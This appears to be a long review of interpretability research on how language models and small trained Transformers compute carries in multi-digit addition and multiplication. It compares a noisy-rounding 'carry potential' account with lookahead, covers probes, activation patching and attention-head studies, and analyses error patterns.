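All three checkpoints in this study did best on problems with a carry that runs through every column, getting 96.8% to 100% of them right. They did worst, at 65.6% to 73.8%, on problems with digits that suggest a carry but don't form a long chain. This is surprising, because a model that looks only a few digits ahead should have more trouble with long chains. But these figures combine direct answers with written reasoning, and the long-chain problems were less varied than the others. The test set includes 9999 + 1, for example, which a model could solve by recognising the pattern.

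Dalton also tried to change a carry inside the model while it was writing its steps. Linear probes decoded the carries well, but in 64 attempts, replacing the activations just before a column's calculation never produced the answer expected from the changed carry. A method that learned which part of the activations to swap succeeded in 12.5% of cases for the final model. These tests were stricter than the one on Gemma 2 9B, because a swap counted as a success only if it changed the intended digit and left the rest of the answer intact.

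The model may also be rereading the carry from its own text. Dalton tested this on 51 four-digit problems by blocking attention to parts of the written reasoning. Blocking the sentence that applies a carry disrupted the answer little more than blocking a random sentence. Blocking both that sentence and the one before it, where the model had worked out the carry, disrupted the final model's answers more than blocking a random pair. Blocking both also disrupted other digits, so the missing carry probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

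## Carries: a continuous signal that must be rounded

A model with a one-digit lookahead would know the next column sum exactly and nothing about the columns beyond it. A model could instead combine all the lower columns into one approximate number and round it to get the carry. *The Shape of Addition*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues that models do this and calls the number the carry potential.

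### The carry potential

For any column of a sum, let $r_1$ be the column sum immediately to its right, $r_2$ the next one, and so on. The carry potential is

$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \dots$$

and the incoming carry is $\Phi$ rounded down. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9 and the units digits to 12, so the carry potential at the hundreds is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02 and the carry is 1. In 147 + 252, it is 0.99 and the carry is 0. A small error in estimating $\Phi$ can therefore change the digit.

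According to the paper, the model has only a noisy estimate, $\Phi + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. It rounds this estimate down. If $\delta$ is the part of $\Phi$ after the decimal point, the probability of a wrong carry is

$$P(\text{error}) = Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $Q(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. The first term covers noise that makes the carry too low, and the second covers noise that makes it too high. The error rate is 50% when $\Phi$ is a whole number. If $\sigma$ is small, it drops to almost nothing halfway between two whole numbers, which gives the curve the shape of a row of bathtubs.

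### Errors in ten-digit sums

The researchers tested this on Qwen3-4B, which writes one digit per token. They gave it 10,000 problems, each with three ten-digit numbers to add, so the incoming carry could be 0, 1 or 2. They stopped each answer at its first wrong digit, so all the digits before each error they analysed were correct.

Off-by-one errors were most common when the carry potential was near 1 or 2, and rare when it was near 1.5. The formula fitted best with $\sigma$ at about 0.05, where it had an $R^2$ of 0.80. Results were similar for Qwen3-8B on twelve-digit numbers ($\sigma$ of about 0.05) and Gemma 3 4B on ten-digit numbers (about 0.07), with an $R^2$ of about 0.7 for both.

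A short lookahead could also produce the bathtub shape. With three operands, a one-digit lookahead has to guess the carry when the next column sum ends in 8 or 9. The carry potential is then always within 0.2 of a whole number, so errors from guessing would also peak there. The table compares the expected error rates for random digits, averaged over potentials just below and just above a whole number.

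| Distance of $\Phi$ from a whole number | Noisy rounding, $\sigma$ = 0.05 | One-digit lookahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 16% | 44% |
| 0.10 | 2% | 26% |
| 0.15 | 0.1% | 7% |
| 0.20 | 0% | 0% |

The support for noisy rounding thus comes from how narrow the peaks are, and a fitted $\sigma$ of 0.05 implies narrow ones.

The fitted $\sigma$ describes where Qwen3-4B's errors occur better than how many it makes. If noisy rounding with $\sigma$ = 0.05 were the only source of error, the model would get about 65% of its answers completely right. It got 28% right, which is closer to the 39% that a one-digit lookahead would give. The fit leaves out errors larger than one, but these can't explain the gap, because 93% of the errors in the model's test set were off by one. Qwen3-8B has the same fitted $\sigma$, but it got 56% of its twelve-digit sums right, close to the 60% that the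 formula implies.

The fitted noise rises to 0.12 for four operands and 0.25 for five. The noise values for three, four and five operands imply per-digit error rates of about 4%, 10% and 20%. The error rate of a one-digit lookahead would rise less steeply, from 10% to 20%.

### Clusters and paths in the final layer

The paper's other evidence comes from hidden states. The researchers took the state from the last of the model's 36 layers, just before the model wrote the fifth digit of the answer. They plotted these states with UMAP, a method that maps high-dimensional points to two dimensions while keeping close neighbours together as far as possible.

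The states formed ten clusters, one for each digit the model could output, and the incoming carry divided each cluster. For example, a 3 from a column sum of 3 with no carry was separate from a 3 from a column sum of 2 with a carry of 1.

States with the same column sum formed paths between the clusters. For example, if the column sum ends in 1, the correct digit is 1, 2 or 3 for a carry of 0, 1 or 2. States with that column sum lay along one path through the three clusters, roughly in order of their carry potential. Most states that gave wrong answers lay in the gaps between clusters, as if they had shifted along the path towards a neighbouring digit.

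The researchers also trained simple probes on the same final-layer states:

| Property | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Digit the model writes | 98.81% |
| Column sum modulo 10 | 98.60% |
| Incoming carry | 96.84% |
| Correct digit | 94.85% |
| Carry potential, rounded down | 92.08% |
| Whether the written digit is correct | 82.41% |

These results show that the column sum is still present when the model writes its answer, which the output alone wouldn't require. The result for the carry is less informative. The digit the model is about to write has to be in the final state, and together with the column sum it determines the carry the model used. A probe might therefore read the carry without a separate carry signal. The probes also read the carry itself more accurately than the rounded carry potential, so they don't show that the continuous number is the more basic of the two. (The comparison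 isn't quite fair, because the researchers trained the probe for the potential to minimise its average error, not to land on the right side of a whole number.)

The position of the wrong answers also has a simpler explanation. The model converts its final state directly into token probabilities, so a state that gives 4 and 5 similar probabilities is likely to lie between the two clusters, whatever the source of the uncertainty. A model that used a short lookahead would also produce such states when its prediction was uncertain. The smooth order along each path is better evidence for a carry potential, because it relates position to the size of $\Phi$.

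### Steering a digit along its path

In a further test, the researchers used problems whose column sum ends in 3, where a carry of 1 gives 4 and a carry of 2 gives 5. They calculated the direction from the average state for a correct 4 to the average state for a correct 5, then added different amounts of it to individual states in the final layer.

| Example | Carry potential | Amount needed to change the digit |
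|---|---|---|
| Correct 4 | 1.62 | 0.5 |
| Wrong 5 (should be 4) | 1.96 | −0.1 |
| Wrong 4 (should be 5) | 2.00 | 0.3 |
| Correct 5 | 2.36 | −0.5 |

The two wrong digits, whose carry potentials are close to 2, were easier to change than the correct ones. This fits the theory, but there are only four examples. The result may also have little to do with carries, because the direction from "4" states to "5" states in the final layer must include whatever makes the model write 5 instead of 4. Adding enough of it should therefore produce a 5 regardless of carries.

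A stricter test would use the same direction on a problem with a different column sum. The direction should turn a 7 into an 8 if it represents a larger carry, but push the 7 towards 5 if it represents the output digit.

### How the predictions differ from lookahead

The two theories make very different predictions for some simple sums. The next table gives the probability of a wrong hundreds digit under each theory, using $\sigma$ = 0.05 for illustration. That value of $\sigma$ comes from a harder task and another model, so the exact percentages matter less than the contrasts.

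| Sum | Tens and units column sums | $\Phi$ | Noisy rounding | One-digit lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 147 + 255 = 402 | 9, 12 | 1.02 | 34% | 50% |
| 140 + 250 = 390 | 9, 0 | 0.90 | 2% | 50% |
| 150 + 250 = 400 | 10, 0 | 1.00 | 50% | 0% |
| 149 + 249 = 398 | 8, 18 | 0.98 | 34% | 0% |

Under noisy rounding, errors depend only on how close $\Phi$ is to a whole number, however the columns combine to produce it.

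The prediction for 150 + 250 looks implausible for such an easy sum. Reducing the noise would not help, because when $\Phi$ is exactly 1, noise of any size pushes it below 1 half the time. Placing the cutoff slightly below the whole number could avoid this. With two columns to the right, the largest potential that should not produce a carry is 0.99, so a cutoff of 0.995 would work.

Baeumel and colleagues reported test scores for problems whose tens digits sum to 9, and these scores allow a rough comparison. The predicted scores below are averages over random units digits.

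| | Carry from the units | No carry from the units |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy rounding, $\sigma$ = 0.05 | 68% | 76% |
| Noisy rounding, $\sigma$ = 0.03 | 76% | 85% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 68% | 75% |
| Mistral 7B | 77% | 71% |
| Gemma 7B | 81% | 86% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94% | 80% |

Noisy rounding fits Gemma 2 2B almost exactly and Gemma 7B closely. It explains how the models can do much better than a one-digit lookahead and still make most of their errors in these cases. It fits Gemma 2 9B less well, because noise that is equally likely to be positive or negative should make the problems with a carry slightly harder. To fit better, that model's estimate would also need a small upward bias.

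Results on problems where the tens digits produce a carry by themselves fit lookahead better than noisy rounding. About a fifth of these problems should have a tens sum of exactly 10, so noisy rounding with $\sigma$ = 0.05 predicts two or three errors per 100 problems. Mistral and the two Gemma 2 models made only one error in 300. With less noise, rounding would predict fewer errors but would no longer fit Gemma 2 2B's other scores.

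One wrong answer printed in *The Shape of Addition*, however, favors noisy rounding over a one-digit lookahead. The model added 651,507,672,825, 369,229,089,834 and 294,552,136,401, and wrote a 9 instead of an 8 in the millions. The column to the right sums to 7, which can't produce a carry even with the largest possible incoming carry of 2, so a one-digit lookahead would not make this mistake. The carry potential is 0.899, and noisy rounding with $\sigma$ = 0.05 would produce such an error about 2% of the time.

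### Data that would decide

The most useful data would be a digit's error rate for each pair of sums in the two columns to its right. When the nearer column sums to 9 and there is no carry, noisy rounding predicts that errors become more common as the farther column's sum rises from 0 to 9. With two operands and $\sigma$ = 0.05, the error rate at the hundreds digit would rise from 2% to 42%. A one-digit lookahead predicts a constant rate. Under noisy rounding, errors should also occur when the nearer column sums to 8 or 10, but not under lookahead.

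Bie and colleagues could probably make this comparison with the answers they collected from larger models. They defined close carries by the next column's total, which is exactly $10\Phi$ rounded down. A carry is therefore close when the carry potential $\Phi$ is at most 0.1 below a whole number or less than 0.1 above it. Errors should cluster there if the model rounds a noisy carry potential, but also if it looks ahead only one digit.

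The two theories differ on which digits lead to these errors. For long random numbers, noisy rounding implies that about 27% of close carry errors come from digit sums of 8 or 10 before any incoming carry when $\sigma$ = 0.05, and about 11% when $\sigma$ = 0.02. A one-digit lookahead implies that none do.

The apparent independence of the errors doesn't show whether rounding is noisy or every close carry has the same risk of error. Noisy rounding makes some close carries much riskier than others, but when the digits are random, these differences mostly average out, so the first error should appear at about the same places either way.

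### Multiplication does not follow the curve

The same formula fitted multiplication poorly in Qwen3.5-2B. Multiplication involves adding partial products, so rounding of a noisy carry should appear there too if it were a general feature of arithmetic in language models. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) fitted the formula to products of two-digit numbers. The best fit had a $\sigma$ of 0.13 and an $R^2$ of −1.74, so it predicted the error rates worse than their average would. The errors did not cluster near whole numbers.

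Carry potentials are much larger in multiplication, reaching 17 for 99 × 99, and the model may make mistakes in the partial products before it adds them. The formula could therefore fail even if the final addition involved noisy rounding.

The wrong digits are stronger evidence of a different kind of error. In the tens column, 92.7% of them had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct digit. A carry that is off by one always changes the digit's parity, so it can't explain most of these errors. Off-by-one errors were common only in the highest columns, where they made up 64% of the errors in the ten-thousands and 85% in the hundred-thousands.

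### Are the output digits on a circle?

*The Shape of Addition* also claims that the clusters for the output digits in the final layer run in order from 0 to 9, with 0 and 9 far apart, rather than forming a closed circle. The paper suggests that this gap makes it hard for the model to confuse 0 and 9.

This doesn't fit easily with the paper's error formula, which depends only on the carry potential. When a column sum ends in 9, an extra carry turns the 9 into a 0, and under the formula this is as likely as turning a 4 into a 5. If the gap prevents such errors, the formula needs a term for the column sum.

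A model could also avoid confusing 9 and 0 by using what it has already written. In 147 + 255, once the model has written the 4, the tens digit can't be 9. The hundreds digits add up to only 3, so the tens column must have carried, which requires a total of at least 10. The digit to the left always shows whether a column carried, and because the researchers stopped each answer at its first error, that digit was always correct. This could also explain the gap, because if the model is rarely unsure whether to write 9 or 0, few states will lie between those clusters, and UMAP will be less likely to place the clusters close together.

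The open line is compatible with the circles that Levy and Geva found, because they studied numbers in the prompt, not digits the model was about to write. Two digits can also be neighbours in a circular probe's plane but far apart overall. A linear map can usually place ten separate clusters on a circle even if they aren't arranged in one. This may partly explain why circular probes could read the next answer digit in Gemma 2 2B.

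The representation also depends on the layer. In Qwen3-4B, information about the digit appears suddenly at layer 24. In a UMAP projection, the states at that layer form an ellipse, which splits into separate paths in later layers. *Addition in Four Movements* describes a similar order in Llama 3 8B, where column sums and carries become readable in the middle layers and the states match the output tokens only near the end. The periodic neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B are also in a middle layer, layer 18.

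The change from layer to layer is especially clear in a small six-layer model that *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (Satariyan, Cousin and Biau, 2026) trained to multiply four-digit numbers. Its embeddings for the digits 0 to 9 form a circle. After the fourth layer, the states just before one of the answer's middle digits form a ring ordered by the incoming carry, which can be as high as 30. After the last layer, they cluster by output digit instead. So circles in the early and middle layers are compatible with separate clusters at the end, although this model learned a different task from Qwen3-4B's.

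Nearly all of the small model's remaining errors were also off by one. Satariyan and colleagues point out that either a carry that is off by one or a small error in a digit's position on its circle would produce such errors. In Qwen3-4B, addition errors cluster near whole-number carry potentials, which favours the carry explanation, because errors in the digit's own position should not depend on the columns to its right.

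### What the UMAP pictures can establish

UMAP can distort large distances, so the gap between 0 and 9 in a two-dimensional picture is weak evidence by itself. The researchers scored how well the picture preserves each point's 50 nearest neighbours and got 0.995 out of 1, but this is little evidence that it places distant clusters accurately. Principal component analysis, a linear method, showed the ten digit clusters but not the paths, and its two dimensions captured only 18% of the variation.

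The plots also depend on the projection settings. A version of UMAP that keeps the layers aligned with one another showed the final layer's paths as separate pieces instead of a continuous structure, which the researchers regard as an artefact of the alignment. With four operands, the paths overlapped in two dimensions and separated only in three.

Better evidence comes from the original 2,560-dimensional space, where the researchers measured how similar the states on each path were to a typical state in the middle of that path. Similarity decreased steadily as the carry potential moved away from the middle in either direction, except on the paths for column sums ending in 8 and 9, which would have to cross from 9 to 0. The gap between 9 and 0 therefore seems to be real in the final layer, whatever causes it.

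Most of this analysis covers only Qwen3-4B at one digit of the answer. The two other language models showed similar clusters and paths, but they also write one digit per token. The researchers did not test models with multi-digit tokens, but they expect those models to use a similar structure, with carries that are harder to separate from the digits.

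## Digits and carries in small models trained on arithmetic

Small models trained only on arithmetic are easier to analyze than models trained on general text, which learn arithmetic as a by-product and let researchers examine only parts of their internal workings. In some small models, researchers have traced a carry from the column that produces it to the digit it changes. Most of these small models receive numbers of a fixed length with one digit per token, so finding the right column is much easier for them than for a language model.

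### One attention head per column

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer Transformer with three attention heads to add five-digit numbers, writing the leading digit first. For each digit of the answer, the heads attend to three neighbouring columns. The table shows what they do for the thousands digit.

| Head | Column | What it finds out |
|---|---|---|
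| Third | Thousands | The last digit of the column sum |
| Second | Hundreds | Whether the digits sum to less than 9, exactly 9, or more |
| First | Tens | Whether the digits sum to 10 or more |

For the next digit, all three heads move one column to the right. Quirke and Barez propose that the MLP then looks up the answer digit from the 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations, but they did not test this step.

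Replacing the third head's output with its average raised the model's loss (its training error) on sums without carries from 0.05 to 3.7. Doing the same to either other head raised it only to 0.08. So the third head adds the digits. The result is little evidence of whether the other two detect carries, because these sums contain none.

This scheme looks two columns ahead. It can handle 45 + 55 = 100, but not 445 + 555 = 1000, where the carry has to pass through two columns that sum to 9. The model did well on the first kind of sum and badly on the second. With random digits, such a failure should occur in about 1.35% of five-digit sums, while a model that looked only one column ahead and ignored any carry into that column would fail on about 17%. When Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained a one-layer model again, it got 1.26% of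 a million sums wrong. If the test sums were random, this rate fits looking two columns ahead well. But one wrong answer they quote, 0901 for 555 + 446 = 1001, fits looking only one column ahead. Looking two columns ahead would give 0001.

### Resolving a run of nines

Quirke and colleagues then trained deeper models, mostly with two or three layers and around 10 million parameters, on numbers of 5 to 15 digits. Long cascades are rare in random sums, so they adjusted 60% of the training problems to include more hard cases. Of their 46 models, 29 made fewer than ten mistakes per million problems.

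They explain this accuracy with an algorithm that gives each column one of three carry states. The state is 1 if the column's digits sum to 10 or more, 0 if they sum to 8 or less, and U (uncertain) if they sum to 9. In the units column a 9 counts as 0, because no carry can arrive there. To combine two neighbouring columns, the algorithm keeps the left column's state if it is 0 or 1, and otherwise takes the right column's state, which may also be U.

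Their example of a cascading carry is 555 + 448 = 1003.

| Column | Digits | Last digit of the sum | Carry state | Resolved outgoing carry | Answer digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 5 + 8 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Tens | 5 + 4 | 9 | U | 1 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 5 + 4 | 9 | U | 1 | 0 |
| Thousands | – | 0 | – | – | 1 |

The model can start from the left by combining the hundreds and tens, which gives U, and then combining that U with the 1 from the units, which gives 1. It therefore has the carry into the thousands before it writes the first digit. For 555 + 443, the units state is 0, so every carry is 0 and the answer is 998.

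The researchers tested the resolved carry on four models by swapping activations between problems. When a swap changed only the carry that decides a digit, exactly that digit of the answer changed. Swaps that left the carry the same had no such effect. In a five-digit model, they kept 48 of 152 components (attention heads or MLPs at particular tokens) and replaced the others' activations with their averages. The model retained 94% of its accuracy, but none when they kept 48 random components instead. When they used activations from other problems as the replacements, which is a harsher test, the model retained 62%.

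The evidence does not fully distinguish three discrete states from the continuous carry potential described in *The Shape of Addition*. When the researchers changed the carry signal gradually, the answer digit switched abruptly at a threshold, which would also happen if the model were rounding a continuous value. In models for 10 to 13 digits, the signals for "carry" and "no carry" were closer together. Quirke and colleagues note that this would fit a place-value code, in which each column counts for less than the one to its left.

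The researchers do not claim that the algorithm transfers to large language models, whose training text contains few cascades, but one finding about their method may. In models that both add and subtract, removing components one at a time missed some of the heads that deliver borrows, because other heads could take over when one was removed. Restoring about ten missed heads in a six-digit model brought subtraction accuracy back to at least 94%. Large language models have many more components, so tests that remove one head or neuron at a time could easily miss parts of their carry mechanisms too.

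### Adding the digits and adding the carry

A separate part of the network can also handle carries. In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) studied two-layer models that add three-digit numbers and output all the digits at once. The first layer adds the digits in each column. Attention in the second layer determines which columns receive a carry, and the last MLP adds it.

With that MLP removed, the model still got 89% to 99% of digits right where no carry was due, but at most 14% where one was. Nearly all the wrong digits were exactly one too low, so the model could still add each column but no longer added the carry. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a similar division in a four-layer model that adds two-digit numbers and was trained to use few attention connections. The model's first layer matches digits by column, and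 its second computes the carry.

Kruthoff's models output every digit in parallel, so writing order causes no difficulty. Their accuracy also depends on the length of the sums in their training data. Similar models trained on three-digit sums solved only 10% to 15% of six-digit ones, but adding 100 six-digit examples to the training set made them nearly perfect.

### Carry heads in pretrained models

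Pretrained models also rely on certain attention heads to carry, but these heads work reliably only over short distances. *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs such as 13337 + 16663 = 30000 and 13337 + 16662 = 29999. The three middle columns each add up to 9 in both sums, but a carry reaches the leading digit only in the first.

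The researchers first looked for the attention heads that matter when the next column produces the carry by itself. The table shows how often three models got the leading digit right in that case, and what happened when they blocked the two most important heads from reading the relevant digits.

| Model | Normal | Two carry heads blocked | Random heads blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 99.2% | 34.8% | 97.0% |
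| Llama 2 7B | 91.2% | 17.5% | 88.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 99.3% | 1.5% | 96.8% |

The models then mostly wrote the digit that would be correct without a carry. As in Kruthoff's small models, adding a column's digits is at least partly separate from adding the carry.

The pretrained models differ on longer cascades. In Mistral 7B, swapping one head's activations changed the probability of the carried digit by up to about 50 percentage points when the carry came from the next column, but by only about 2 when it had to pass through one 9. The carry information may still be present but spread across many heads. When the carry must pass through three 9s, however, little of that information seems to remain. Mistral got 30% of the digits right when a carry arrived and 80% when none did. These add up to 110%, not far above the 100% expected of a model that can't tell the two cases apart. Gemma 7B's total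 was 118%.

Wang and colleagues also raised Mistral's accuracy on 20-digit sums from 2% to 38% by adjusting these heads while the model ran. Their program first used the operands to work out whether each column would receive a carry and where it came from. The result therefore shows that the heads can pass carries along, but it doesn't show that Mistral can work out the carries itself.

After Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on more problems with cascading carries, it developed an attention head that attends directly to the column where a carry starts, and another that helps it find this column. Blocking either head reduced accuracy on carries that pass through three 9s from 99.7% to between 51% and 56%, close to chance, but did not affect simple carries. Small arithmetic models and pretrained ones may therefore differ partly because ordinary text rarely contains long cascades. The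 fine-tuned model still failed on cascades much longer than those in its training set.

### Failing in stages on longer numbers

A model can also learn every addition rule it needs and still fail on longer numbers. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained tiny Transformers on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. These sums contain every combination of two digits and an incoming carry, so three-digit addition requires no new single-column rule. The tests introduce the other difficulties of longer sums one at a time.

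| Test | Example |
|---|---|
| Familiar two-digit layout | 49 + 07 = 056 |
| Same numbers in a three-digit layout | 049 + 007 = 0056 |
| Three-digit numbers, no carry into the hundreds | 241 + 320 = 0561 |
| Carry into the hundreds | 289 + 173 = 0462 |
| Carry into the thousands | 782 + 289 = 1071 |

The model failed when only the layout of the sums changed. A version with one layer and hidden states of 16 numbers solved 92% of sums in the layout it was trained on, but fewer than 0.1% when they had an extra leading zero. Other ways of marking digit positions did not fix this. Training the model on both layouts raised its accuracy on the longer one to 44% but lowered its accuracy on the original to 59%.

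The next obstacle was that the model had learned to treat the hundreds digit as a carry flag, because in a sum of two-digit numbers that digit is always 0 or 1 and depends only on the carry from the tens. Adding examples that targeted this mistake raised the share of answers with the top two digits correct from almost zero to 69% when no carry entered the hundreds, and to 56% when one did. Adding the same amount of unrelated data had almost no effect.

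Even then, fewer than 5% of whole answers were correct, because the model rarely combined the right upper digits with the right lower ones. In a further comparison, Shintani started from a model with a weaker carry-flag problem. Examples that taught the lower digits together with the correct upper digits brought accuracy to between 54% and 70%, compared with 31% to 42% for a control. In a larger two-layer model, when the upper digits were correct, nearly all the remaining errors were in the tens digit alone. That digit tended to be too low when there was no carry into the hundreds and too high when there was one.

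The order of these stages partly reflects the order in which Shintani fixed them. A different sequence of training examples might have revealed other obstacles. Pretrained models are also unlikely to treat the hundreds digit as a carry flag, because their training data includes numbers of many lengths from the start. The layout problem has a closer counterpart in GPT-3.5. Singh and Strouse found that it added long numbers much better when commas changed how the tokenizer grouped the digits.

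### Digits on a pentagonal prism

Multiplication requires larger carries and more combinations of digits. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues studied a model with two layers and four heads per layer that multiplies four-digit numbers. It reads and writes the units digit first. If $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the digits of the two numbers, the total for column $k$ is

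$$\hat{c}_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1},$$

where $r_{k-1}$ is the incoming carry. The answer digit and the outgoing carry follow from this total as in addition. For 12 × 34, the units total is 2 × 4 = 8. The tens total is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, which gives a 0 and a carry of 1. The hundreds total is 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 408.

The model that learned this task arranges the digits in its last layer on a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagonal end and the odd digits on the other. A digit's position around its pentagon depends on its remainder modulo 5.

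| Angle | Remainder modulo 5 | Even pentagon | Odd pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 72° | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 144° | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 216° | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| 288° | 4 | 4 | 9 |

Each corner therefore stands for one pair of remainders modulo 2 and 5. The digits 4 and 5 are neighbours on a ten-position circle, but on the prism they are on different pentagons and at different angles.

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* reports that a formula with waves of periods 10, 5 and 2 explained a median of 99% of the variation in the last layer's scores for the ten digits, but only 84% in the embeddings. The 84% is less impressive than it sounds, because the formula's five wave components would explain about 56% of random variation across ten digits. The paper also reports a perfect fit with more waves, but this is guaranteed because a formula with ten terms can fit any ten values. The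 researchers did not edit the prism formed by the digit representations to see whether the answer changed, so the prism is evidence only of how the model represents digits, not of how it uses them.

### How the model combines partial products

The attention patterns show that a head in the first layer typically attends to one digit from each number, such as $a_1$ and $b_1$, and stores the result at an earlier token. When the model writes an answer digit, heads in the second layer retrieve the pairs it needs. For the hundreds digit, these include $a_2b_0$, $a_1b_1$ and $a_0b_2$, as well as the pairs that contribute to the carry.

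If a head gives a share $\alpha$ of its attention to the first digit and the rest to the second, its output is approximately

$$\alpha A_i + (1-\alpha) B_j,$$

where $A_i$ and $B_j$ are the vectors it reads from the two digits. The set of all such outputs is a Minkowski sum, which one gets by adding every point of one shape to every point of another. Plotted, the outputs form ten clusters, one for each value of the first digit, and each cluster contains a smaller copy of the same arrangement for the second.

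This step only adds vectors. Its output encodes the digits 3 and 7, but a later nonlinear step has to compute their product, 21. If the head divides its attention equally between the two digits, 3 and 7 give the same vector as 7 and 3, which doesn't matter because their product is the same.

### Why standard training fails

The successful model learned through implicit chain of thought. At first, its training examples included written calculation steps. The researchers then removed a few more tokens from these steps in each round until only the problem and the answer remained. The final model got every test problem right. The same network trained only on problems and answers got about 1% right, although about 81% of its digits were correct. A model with 12 layers did no better.

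With standard training, the network quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the hundreds digit. It never learned the four in between, which depend on many products and a long series of carries. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports a similar pattern when one factor has a single digit. There, the model quickly learns the units digit and learns the other digits from the leading one down.

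Bai and colleagues conclude that training gets stuck before the model finds the products it needs. To test this, they added a second training target that required two attention heads to predict the column total $\hat{c}_k$. The two-layer network then reached 99% accuracy without training on written steps, which is good evidence that the missing total was the obstacle. The total is also a value code, since a linear probe can read it as one quantity, even though the model represents the final digit on a prism.

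The failure may depend on how the problem is laid out. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that writing the digits in a single line creates the long-distance dependencies. When the digit products are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only nearby information, and a model with 321 parameters is enough.

### A blank position for each carry

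Adding a space token before each digit, a much smaller change of layout, also helps. Satariyan and colleagues trained a six-layer model with 4.8 million parameters to multiply four-digit numbers and write the leading digit of the answer first. Without the spaces, it got 1% of the answers right. With them, three training runs reached 89%, 80% and 78%. The model wrote no intermediate steps, but its training data included extra problems with many carries.

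The model predicts each digit from the space just before it. Satariyan and colleagues suggest that this helps because the space has no digit to represent. Without spaces, the same hidden state has to represent one digit and predict the next. They did not test this explanation against others, such as the extra tokens giving the model more computation per digit, and they trained the version without spaces only once.

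In the middle layers, the ring that represents the incoming carry forms at the spaces. To test whether the model uses this ring, the researchers took a problem with a carry of 10 and replaced the state before the thousands digit with the state from a problem with a carry of 5. They chose pairs of problems whose digit products in that column had the same or nearly the same sum. The model wrote the digit implied by the new carry in 46% of cases when the state was swapped after the third layer, 67% after the fourth and 84% after the fifth. Swapping it before the third layer had little effect.

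They repeated the test with other carries, and the thousands digit changed by the expected amount in 95% to 100% of cases. But the column sums in each pair matched, so the state could contain the column's total, including the carry, instead of the carry alone. Testing pairs with different column sums would distinguish these possibilities.

The carry reaches other columns less directly. For the ten-thousands digit, it first appears at the space before the next higher digit, which also depends on it. Swapping the state there worked in 36% to 39% of cases after the third and fourth layers. Some of the information reaches the column's own space only later, and swapping the state there after the fifth layer worked in 15% of cases.

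Pretrained models never get a blank position before every digit, and their multiplication errors look different from the small model's. The small model's remaining errors were almost always off by one, whereas most of the wrong tens digits that Bolton and colleagues found in Qwen3.5-2B had the right parity. This pattern would fit a code that stores parity separately from the remainder modulo 5, as the prism does, but it doesn't prove that Qwen has such a code.

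## What wrong answers show

Levy and Geva took errors scattered across digits as a sign that models store numbers digit by digit, since noise in a single stored value should mostly produce answers close to the correct one. But several other faults also scatter errors across digits, so the pattern is evidence of misread digits only if those faults can be ruled out.

### Sums of seven numbers

Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B a set of 5,000 addition problems, each with seven numbers that add up to less than 1,000. The model gets about half of such sums right when the numbers have two digits. Most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the units digit.

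GPT-4o made enough mistakes to analyse only on longer sums. With 15 operands (the paper's main text gives 20), most of its errors were multiples of 10. When the operands had more digits instead, errors in multiples of 100 and 1,000 also appeared.

A single noisy value doesn't fit these counts. Only one whole number in ten is a multiple of 10, so errors spread smoothly around the correct sum would be multiples of 10 only about 10% of the time. Levy and Geva go further and suggest that the model behaves as if it misreads a digit of the input. That doesn't follow, because at least three other faults also give errors of exactly 10:

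- The model carries 2 into the tens column instead of 3.
- It adds up the seven tens digits and gets 34 instead of 35.
- It knows the units digit exactly but the size of the sum only roughly, as in the two-pathway account of Claude 3.5 Haiku. If the size estimate is more than 5 off, the model picks the wrong number with the right last digit, although it never stored a tens digit.

The share of single-digit errors doesn't distinguish between these causes either. The next table shows the share each cause would produce if all digits were equally common in the answer and the model made no other mistakes.

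| Fault | Size of the error | Errors with one wrong digit |
|---|---|---|
| The stored value is off by 2 | 2 | 80% |
| The carry into the tens is off by one | 10 | 90% |
| The model reads an operand's tens digit as a random other digit | 10 to 90 | 63% |
| The answer's own tens digit is faulty | 10 to 90 | 100% |

Many mixtures of these faults could produce the observed 80%. Even a value code would produce it if its errors were small, but the wrong digit would then nearly always be the units digit.

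Errors of exactly 100 can also occur when the input contains no digits at all. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models to count identical items in a sequence. The counts became unreliable past a length that varied by model, and errors larger than a few items clustered near 100 too many, 100 too few and 50 too few.

To test whether models lose the hundred while writing the answer, Dai and Fan also asked for the count in English words and as separate digits. Of the seven model configurations that followed these instructions, only Gemini 3.7 Flash loses the hundred. Beyond its limit, it was exactly 100 short in 32 of 47 wrong answers written as ordinary numbers, 31 of 62 written in words and 42 of 58 written as separate digits, so the answer format is not the cause. However, the model reasons before it answers and may have lost a group of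 100 items in its reasoning text. The error could also come from a faulty hundreds digit in an internal count, but not from a misread input digit.

### Errors that would separate the causes

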